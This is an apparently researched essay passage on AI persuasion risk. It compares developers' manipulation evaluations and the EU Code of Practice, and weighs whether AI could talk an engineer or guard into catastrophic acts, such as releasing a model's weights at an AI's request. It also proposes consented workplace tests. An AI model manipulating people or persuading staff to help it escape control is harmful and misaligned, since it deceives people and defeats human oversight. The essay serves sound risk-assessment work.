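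Google and OpenAI disagree less about the evidence than their decisions suggest. Both regard manipulation as a slower danger than a biological weapon, and neither has reported a model that can cause a catastrophe through persuasion alone. They differ on whether to keep measuring a danger that hasn't yet become severe. Because Google still measures it, someone would notice if models suddenly became better at manipulation. OpenAI's rules can limit known kinds of misuse, but its investigations of influence operations start only after somebody has run one. Like Google, xAI assesses harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

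The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, developers of the most capable models must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, hosts a framework text for developers built around the same four risks.

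The Code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what people believe or do by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It requires signatories to look for this dangerous capability, whereas Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulative techniques that are already harming people or are likely to. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it still has to assess manipulation in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks it.

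### What nobody has tested

Sceptics have a strong case. No experiment has found a form of persuasion that works on anyone whenever it is used, and events have so far supported Simon's doubts about real-world influence.

The experiments also involve very small stakes. Claude got people to give about 21p to a good cause from money they had just received. An engineer who released a model's weights at an AI's request would risk their career and possibly prison, and would know that it was forbidden. The donation results are not a sound basis for predicting whether an AI could persuade someone to do that.

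But this second argument also limits what sceptics can conclude. Nobody has tested whether AI can talk a guard into a catastrophic act, because an experiment that could settle the question would have to risk the act itself. Even milder tests are difficult. King writes that Google is still working out how to test ethically whether AI can manipulate people about deeply held personal beliefs, and warns that the results so far don't necessarily predict behaviour outside the laboratory. The lack of evidence for high-stakes persuasion is therefore much less reassuring than the lack of mass effects, which people have at least looked for.

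People have talked others into terrible acts. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists, who made the nerve gas it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But recruits to such groups usually spend months or years among other members, cut off from anyone who might object. It is uncertain whether a chatbot could take the place of such a group. Allan Brooks's month with ChatGPT suggests that an AI can sustain someone's false belief for weeks, though he didn't harm anyone and eventually rejected the belief himself.

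People who take the risk seriously also reply that models are still improving, but the evidence that newer models are more persuasive is mixed. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the newer models that argued for conspiracy theories were more persuasive than GPT-4o. In Google's tests, three successive models did about equally well, possibly because a short typed conversation leaves limited room for improvement. An agent that can contact hundreds of people, remember what each said and come back the next day could be more dangerous even if it were no more persuasive in a ten-minute chat. Google plans to study agents, voice and video, but its published results on manipulation don't cover any of them.

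Researchers could learn more without endangering anyone. Many companies already send their staff simulated phishing emails to see who falls for them. If employees gave general consent in advance, a company could have an AI ask them for approvals that look important but do nothing, then count how many agree, refuse or report the request. That wouldn't show what anyone would do with thousands of lives at stake, but it would replace the invented 1% and 5% with measured numbers for at least one kind of workplace.
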